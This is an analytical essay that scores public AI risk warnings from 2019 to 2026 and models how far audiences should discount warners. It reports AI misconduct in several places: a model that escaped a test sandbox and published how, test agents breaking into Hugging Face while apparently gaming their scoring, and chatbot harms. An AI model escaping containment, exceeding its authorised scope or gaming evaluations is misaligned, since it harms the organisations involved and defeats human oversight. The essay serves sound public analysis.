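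OpenAI's warning about the misuse of GPT-2 had no deadline, so it can't be scored as right or wrong. A critic could still call it unfulfilled, because the full model became public and no wave of misuse followed. The Decoder suggests that the harms failed to appear partly because people already had alternatives to GPT-2. This explanation supports the critic, since it means OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of harm. A defender can answer that machine-written spam is hard to detect, and that OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the text became more reliable.

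### Two statements without a date

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which gathered 31,810 signatures, said AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It presented specific dangers as questions, such as whether people should automate away all the jobs, risk losing control of civilisation or let machines flood the media with propaganda.

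The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Nobody paused, and civilisation did not collapse in that time. The letter can't be scored as a correct warning or a false alarm because it gave no date for any harm. Six months was the length of the pause it requested, not a deadline for disaster.

The same is true of the sentence that hundreds of researchers and executives signed that May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. That is a claim about priorities, so someone could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

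This statement started turning into a stronger claim on the day it came out, when the Center announced in its own headline that scientists had warned of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had put the two risks on the same list of priorities, but they hadn't said they were equally large.

### Hinton's five to 20 years

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. In an interview broadcast that May, he said that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years away" (KUNC, *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans*, 2023). He had previously thought it was 30 to 50 years away.

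His fuller estimate was less definite. Technology Times quotes him as expecting the crunch in five to 20 years, but not ruling out a year or two, or 100 years. Analytics India Magazine reports that in his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, he gave a 0.5 probability that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years.

The warning is therefore still pending. The five-year period ends in 2028 and the 20-year period in 2043 or 2044, depending on which statement is used. If the chance is the same every year, a forecast of 50% within 20 years implies a 91% chance that the event would not have happened by November 2026, so Hinton has lost almost no credibility yet. People who already count him as wrong are treating the early end of his range as a deadline.

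Hinton's date was for AI that is smarter than people. He said such systems "could" decide to take over, but he gave no date for that in the 2023 interview. PPC Land's headline, *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades*, attaches the date to the takeover, so a reader who saw only the headline would hold him to a much stronger claim.

### Propaganda and the 2024 elections

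In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it remarkably accurate overall. Two of the events he predicted came early: the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025. But the rise he predicted in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

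This is the only warning in the sample that counts as unfulfilled. A defender could call it partly fulfilled, because people do use AI to make propaganda. Second Thoughts quotes one of Kokotajlo's later co-authors as acknowledging that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", but not as denying that people have tried it.

Many people feared that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a United States Senate hearing that AI disinformation was a significant concern with an election due the following year. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. But there is no good evidence that AI fakes changed the result of a national election that year.

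Altman's warning can't strictly be scored, because he named a period but no checkable event, and a concern can be reasonable even if nothing comes of it. But a listener who took him to mean that AI would seriously distort the election should call the warning unfulfilled, and most of the audience probably understood such warnings that way.

### Biological misuse and jobs

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave two warnings with fairly clear time frames. In July 2023, he told a Senate hearing that within two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks unless companies and governments put safeguards in place. The three years ended in July 2026 with no publicly known attack of this kind.

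The evidence on whether AI now gives such help is mixed. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which novices with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not complete significantly more of a set of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. This is evidence against the idea that those models could turn beginners into experts, but it is weaker evidence about people who already have training or about models from 2026.

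The companies' own assessments suggest the opposite. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades a similar prediction by Kokotajlo and his co-authors as on track because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capability to High and Anthropic had adopted stricter protections. But companies raise these ratings partly as a precaution. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons.

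The best code for Amodei's warning is "condition not met", because companies did add safeguards. A sceptic could fairly prefer "unfulfilled", reasoning that the safeguards had little to prevent because the trial found no clear benefit to novices.

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the warning is still pending. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they reported no widespread displacement.

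That gap could be the start of the fall that Amodei described, or a smaller and more lasting change. Firms may also have hired fewer young people for other reasons, since exposed jobs such as programming had boomed just beforehand. Hinton has grown more worried about jobs too. PPC Land quotes him saying he would be "very worried" if he worked in a call centre, but he gives no date there by which to score the warning.

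### "AI 2027" grades itself

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own research and far surpass human ability during 2027, with one hopeful ending and one disastrous one. The title led many readers to think they expected all this in 2027, but in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been only the most likely single year. Their median dates, by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

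The scenario also made many checkable predictions about 2025, which its authors graded early the next year.

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of software repair by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
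| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace they predicted, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% is an average over categories, which they used because seven of the 15 separate predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%.

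One grade also depends on which version of the forecast is used. AI Futures Project found that progress in the length of coding tasks AI could complete was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from its model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on its published graph, which contained an error. The higher figure is a fairer test of the model, but an audience should use the lower one because it could act only on the graph it saw.

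The very low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research has caused another argument. In the discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that the grade mainly reflects a lower estimate of where AI started in early 2025, rather than slower progress since then. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that the original forecast rested partly on a mistake about the starting point.

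If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power to slow, which moves those dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) described events as close to on track, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

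By late November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Zvi, in the newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time*, written after a new report on AI progress, gave slightly less than a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. The scenario is still pending, and people should score it on its April 2025 estimates, not on these newer ones.

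Two other forecasts will come due at about the same time. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the series' major predictions, rating three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fall behind, which was part of the series' argument about rivalry between countries. The three predictions rated on track could still turn out wrong, even after years on schedule.

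Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, defines the term precisely enough to test, and puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%. Unless they agree on a definition before the deadline, Anthropic could say in 2027 that its prediction came true when Redwood Research would say it had not.

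### The warnings that 2026 supported

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software first.

The announcement resembled OpenAI's in 2019 but included much more evidence. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one in every major operating system and web browser. Some had gone unnoticed for decades. In a test on known flaws in the browser Firefox, the previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

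Most of these figures came from a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful, but outsiders had seen a similar change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said AI-written security reports had suddenly gone from laughable to useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in May that AI's ability to do such work on its own was advancing rapidly. The developer Simon Willison said calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create a buzz, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

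Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's ability therefore have good support. Its warning about harm from a general release is untested, because Anthropic didn't release the model generally. Under strict coding, the warning is "condition not met", but someone who takes it to be about ability alone could call it fulfilled.

Anthropic also warned that the model could act outside its instructions. According to The Decoder, an earlier version had escaped from a closed test environment and published details of how it did so. Anthropic said that the final version misbehaved less often than older models but could do more damage when it did. It advised partners not to leave the model unsupervised where it could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

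Serious incidents followed within months. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

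Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, treat the Hugging Face attack as a near miss for something far worse. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that it unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents neither saw people as obstacles nor tried to seize full control. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, which supports a milder reading.

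On either reading, agents went far outside their authorized scope and harmed real organisations, which is a smaller version of what people who fear a loss of control have described. But Anthropic's April warning did not specify a time period or a minimum level of harm, so Anthropic gets neither credit nor blame for it, as with the pause letter. An observer could credit Anthropic by counting the warning as partly fulfilled, but should then also be willing to blame OpenAI for the quiet years after GPT-2.

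Christiano made a more definite warning of his own in November 2026, when he said that an out-of-control group of AI models could try to overthrow a government, and even succeed, as early as 2027. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate is conditional and has no deadline, so if no such attempt happens in 2027, it would count only slightly against him.

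### The record, coded

The table shows where the warnings stood at the end of November 2026. "Other reading" is the code that a reasonable critic or defender might choose instead.

| Warning | Claim | Period | Probability | Outcome so far | Code (confidence) | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People could misuse GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | None | None | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Not scorable (medium) | Unfulfilled |
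| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda will rise | By 2026 | None | Less than feared | Unfulfilled (medium) | Partly fulfilled |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Advanced AI can pose profound risks | None | None | No pause | Not scorable (high) | None |
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI will become smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 50% in 20 years, added in 2024 | Not yet | Pending (high) | None |
| Altman, May 2023 | AI disinformation is a concern for the coming election | November 2024 | None | Fakes, but no known effect on a national result | Not scorable (low) | Unfulfilled |
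| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | None | None | No extinction | Not scorable (high) | None |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Without safeguards, AI could enable many more biological attackers | 2 to 3 years | "Substantial risk" | Safeguards added; no known attack | Condition not met (low) | Unfulfilled |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI will arrive | By 2027 | None | Not yet | Pending (high) | None |
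| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI will arrive | Early 2027 | None | Not yet | Pending (medium) | None |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | AI will automate its own research and far surpass people | 2027 most likely | Median somewhat later | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 | Pending (high) | None |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1 to 5 years | None | A gap for young workers; no widespread displacement | Pending (high) | None |
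| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview would endanger software | None | None | Ability well supported; no general release | Condition not met (medium) | Fulfilled |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Unsupervised agents could do harm that is hard to reverse | None | None | Agents broke into real organisations | Not scorable (low) | Partly fulfilled |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI models could try to overthrow a government | As early as 2027 | About 50% for a takeover if nobody slows down | Not yet | Pending (high) | None |

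Under the strict codes, only one warning has been settled, and it failed, so the false-alarm ratio is 100% from a sample of one. A critic who chose every harsher reading would count four failures and no successes, while a defender who chose every kinder reading would count three full or partial successes and no failures. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how one interprets the ambiguous wording of the original warnings.

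Three of the critic's four failures also overlap, because the warnings about GPT-2, propaganda and the 2024 elections all concern large-scale deception with AI-generated content. They are good evidence that people overestimated how soon such content would have large effects, but much weaker evidence about warnings of hacking or loss of control, which depend on different abilities.

### Harms that arrived without a prominent warning

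A list of warnings can show false alarms but not misses, which are harms that no one warned about. To find misses, someone has to start with the harms and check whether anyone warned of them beforehand.

AI 2027 also missed with its prediction that, by late 2025, ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project calls the incident a potential counterexample. The prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, but Grok's was only partly provoked.

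Emotional harm from chatbots is a more serious case. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. No earlier warning in the sample mentions this danger, though it was partly foreseen. In a 2021 paper that the pause letter cites, Weidinger and colleagues discussed the risk that people would trust humanlike chatbots too much, but that risk received far less attention than fake news or extinction.

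AI-written security reports also created an unexpected problem for the volunteers who maintain free software. At first, many of the reports were wrong. They have since become more useful, but they still take time to handle, and The Decoder reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, now spends hours a day on them. OpenAI included spam in its 2019 list, but it didn't foresee that people would use AI to send maintainers so many security reports, or that many of them would be correct.

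These three cases can't give a hit rate, because they are just the ones that came to public notice. A fair estimate would require taking every harm above a set size from a register of AI incidents and checking whether anyone had prominently warned of it beforehand. The rate would depend on how specific a warning had to be to count. "AI could harm vulnerable people" would cover the chatbot lawsuit, but also almost any other harm.

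## How far should AI warnings now be discounted?

An audience that gives AI warners an even chance of being good sources should still heed them, because it has seen the outcomes of so few of their warnings. Someone who started with little trust and judges the ambiguous cases harshly can already reasonably ignore some warners. The two-type model can quantify both positions.

### Putting the record into the model

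The 14 coded warnings fall into three kinds. Six came from AI companies or their leaders and concerned what AI systems might soon do: GPT-2, the 2024 elections, biological attacks, the arrival of powerful AI, and the two warnings about Mythos Preview. Seven came mainly from researchers worried about long-run catastrophe. These include Kokotajlo's forecast about propaganda, a different subject, because it is part of his record. The remaining warning, Amodei's about entry-level jobs, concerned economic disruption.

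Nobody has measured how often good and poor AI warners are right, so the inputs below are assumptions and the results calculated from them are only illustrative. Economic warnings get the highest precision because new technology has disrupted jobs many times before. Each audience starts with 50% trust.

| Kind of warning | Example of a response | Cost-loss threshold | Good source is right | Poor source is right | Chance that a first warning comes true |
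|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers on their own systems | A firm urgently checks its software | 5% | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Researchers on catastrophe | A government pays for safety tests and emergency plans | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Economic disruption | A worker retrains | 10% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

The next table also takes into account the record of AI warnings. Each cell gives the number of further false alarms after which the audience should stop heeding that kind of warning, with the chance that the next such warning comes true in brackets.

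| Kind of warning | Strict codes | Critic's reading | Defender's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 7 (16%) | 4 (9.5%) | 23 (30%) |
| Researchers | 22 (4.8%) | 22 (4.8%) | 67 (9.9%) |
| Economic disruption | 4 (22.5%) | 4 (22.5%) | 4 (22.5%) |

The critic counts the developers' warnings about GPT-2, the elections and biological attacks as three failures. On that count, their next warning is about 40% less likely to come true, but the chance is still nearly twice the threshold. The defender counts both Mythos Preview warnings as successes.

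The figure of 67 for researchers deserves little weight, because it depends on counting a partly correct forecast about propaganda as evidence of skill at predicting catastrophe. Without that forecast, none of the researchers' warnings has a known outcome, and the figure is 23. Even a critic who counted all seven warnings as failures, breaking the coding rules by including the pending and undated ones, should wait for 16 more failures.

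That wait could last 220 years, if each of the 22 failed warnings covered ten years and one followed another. Several warnings about the same decade would be closer to one test than to several. An audience therefore can't rely on outcomes to decide whether to trust these researchers, and has to examine their evidence.

Developers' warnings can have much earlier deadlines. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian article on an American poll from September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI models could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The audience can check whether this has happened by about September 2027, but he warned only that it could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't.

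The economic figure is so low that a misquotation could use up much of it. Fortune (2026) reported that in January Amodei again predicted that AI would take over software engineers' work within a year and wipe out half of all white-collar jobs within five. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his essay from that month, in which he wrote that AI will "disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. If AI transforms junior jobs but leaves most people employed, Fortune's readers will count a false alarm, but readers of the essay won't.

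### How much depends on the inputs

This table changes one input at a time and uses the strict codes.

| Change | Developers | Researchers | Economic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 22 | 4 |
| Initial trust of 5% | Ignore already | Ignore already | Ignore already |
| Initial trust of 20% | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Initial trust of 80% | 11 | 35 | 7 |
| Protection costs twice as much | 3 | 13 | 1 |
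| Protection costs half as much | 12 | 30 | No limit |
| Good source is right half as often | 9 | 29 | 5 |
| Good source is right twice as often | 4 | 13 | 2 |

Someone who starts with 5% trust should ignore all three kinds of warning from the start, so the record of false alarms doesn't change what that person should do. A worker who can retrain at half the cost should always heed economic warnings, because even a poor source's warning then meets the threshold.

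### The case for heavy discounting

Some critics argue that AI warners are bad at predicting. In March 2026 Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quoted the writer Casey Mock, who called their predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock thinks the warners treat politics as stable and expect people to respond sensibly to careful arguments, so they can't allow for bad faith, impulsiveness or petty rivalries. Marcus adds, from an essay he drafted in the summer of 2025, that it was absurd to expect AGI within two to three years when language models still struggled with basic instructions, planning and causal reasoning.

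Marcus doubts the warners' competence. He says their warnings gave AI companies free publicity, but he presents that as a mistake by well-meaning people. He does not conclude that the danger is small. He thinks even 10 or 20 years would be a short time to prepare, and he fears nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

Only one of the 14 warnings has clearly failed, so the coded record doesn't support "nearly without exception". But Mock's complaint also covers the whole political story that the warners told, which the codes leave out. Marcus's own forecast is still pending too, because the two to three years he dismissed won't end until 2027 or 2028. One of his supporting points was that it was hard to find any field in which language models act without human intervention, but a year later about 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

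Other critics suspect that the people issuing warnings benefit from alarm. Jones uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power, and wonders whether the motive behind each new warning of catastrophe is a stock-market listing or an attempt to burden rivals with regulation. But his examples of failure include Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a person on Mars within ten years. These boasts suggest that technology leaders forecast badly, but not that they exaggerate danger for profit.

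Prospect combines the two charges, arguing that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that the companies now seem to believe it. If they do, they are sincere but biased, and proof of their sincerity wouldn't make their warnings more accurate. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat insiders as experts and believe them too readily, whether they promote AI or fear it, while giving critics little attention.

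Prospect also quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as saying that rules built around a "future fantasy" would lose sight of where the real power lies. His point is more about the cost of responding than the warners' credibility. If heeding warnings of catastrophe takes effort away from reducing present harms, the cost-loss threshold should be higher. Doubling the cost would lower the researchers' figure from 22 to 13.

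*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk and others read none. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants remained more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe. The experiments didn't test how lawmakers divide their time, which may be scarcer than public concern.

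### The case for continuing to listen

The best answer to a charge of incompetence is evidence that outsiders can check. A leading Linux developer and the UK AI Security Institute supported Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Mythos Preview. This supports the company's judgement of what its models can do, but gives much less support to a claim about human extinction, which rests on a longer chain of argument.

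It also does little to rebut the charge of self-interest, since opportunists also warn of real dangers. A critic can accept everything Anthropic said about Mythos Preview and remain just as suspicious of the company's motives.

Warnings are better evidence on that point when the warner sacrifices something. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Kommersant reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not list on the stock market in 2026 because of safety concerns, which counts against the view that the warnings exist to prepare for a listing. This isn't conclusive, because a company that can raise money privately loses less by waiting, and Altman may have had other reasons. Neither case shows that the warner is right.

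### Where the two sides part

Critics and defenders disagree about which warnings count as separate tests. A sceptic who starts with 20% trust in developers and counts three failures should now stop heeding developers' warnings. But the warnings about GPT-2 and the elections both concerned fake content. If they count as one failure, the sceptic should heed the next warning and stop only if it fails too.

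Defenders face the same difficulty, because the two Mythos Preview warnings came in one announcement about one model. Counting them as a single success lowers the defender's figure from 23 to 15. An audience with 50% trust that accepts the critic's reading should tolerate four more false alarms from developers if it treats them as one source. If it judges each company only on its own record, it should tolerate five more from OpenAI and six more from Anthropic.

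People also disagree about how to count events that only partly match a warning. AI agents have broken into real organisations, for example, but they haven't seized control of anything large. Under the assumptions above, a full success is 15 times as likely from a good developer as from a poor one. The ratio should be lower for a partial success, because lesser incidents are more common and poor warners will predict some of them by luck. If it were 2.5, one partial success would raise the strict figure for developers from 7 to 10, whereas a full success would raise it to 15.

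The remaining disagreement is about initial trust, which depends partly on how closely AI warners resemble earlier prophets of doom. A critic who starts at 20% trust and counts three failures should stop listening to developers now, while a defender who starts at 80% and counts two successes should tolerate 27 more false alarms. A clear, dated success would bring them much closer by raising the critic's trust from 8% to 58%, unless the critic actually distrusts the developers' motives.

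### Are people discounting the warnings?

One poll suggests that Americans believe in the danger more than they trust the companies warning of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, held on September 13–15, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of this genuinely believe it, and 26% called the warnings marketing.

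Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The poll can't show that, because people's fears may come from films, the news or their own use of AI. It also took place within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, so it may have measured a temporary peak in fear.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are compatible, because people who distrust the companies have less reason to believe their statements but also less reason to expect them to handle a dangerous technology carefully. In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent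 safety standards even if that slowed them down.

A similar problem affects research on trust in scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that American adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because of doubts about one aspect of their prudence. But people who think AI scientists are reckless have a reason to worry more about AI.

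Americans are also receptive to economic warnings. Seven in ten told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March that AI would cut jobs. Worry has not obviously declined over time, either. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the share who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, though a change that small could be chance. If false alarms were making people tired of warnings, we might expect worry to fall, but the incidents of 2026 could have hidden the effect.

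Polls also measure belief rather than compliance, because people can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without having to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) notes that Americans broadly favour strong rules on AI but rank the issue low when asked to compare it with others.

A single warning can still raise people's estimates of AI risk. In Hoes and Gilardi's first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little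 about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

That pattern is consistent with better-informed people giving less weight to one more message. But the audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and the experts may just have heard the arguments before.

None of these polls or experiments tests how repeated false alarms affect trust in AI warnings. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of participants a warner's unfulfilled predictions, then giving everyone the same new warning from that person. To measure compliance as well as belief, they could let participants give up part of their payment to support a precaution.
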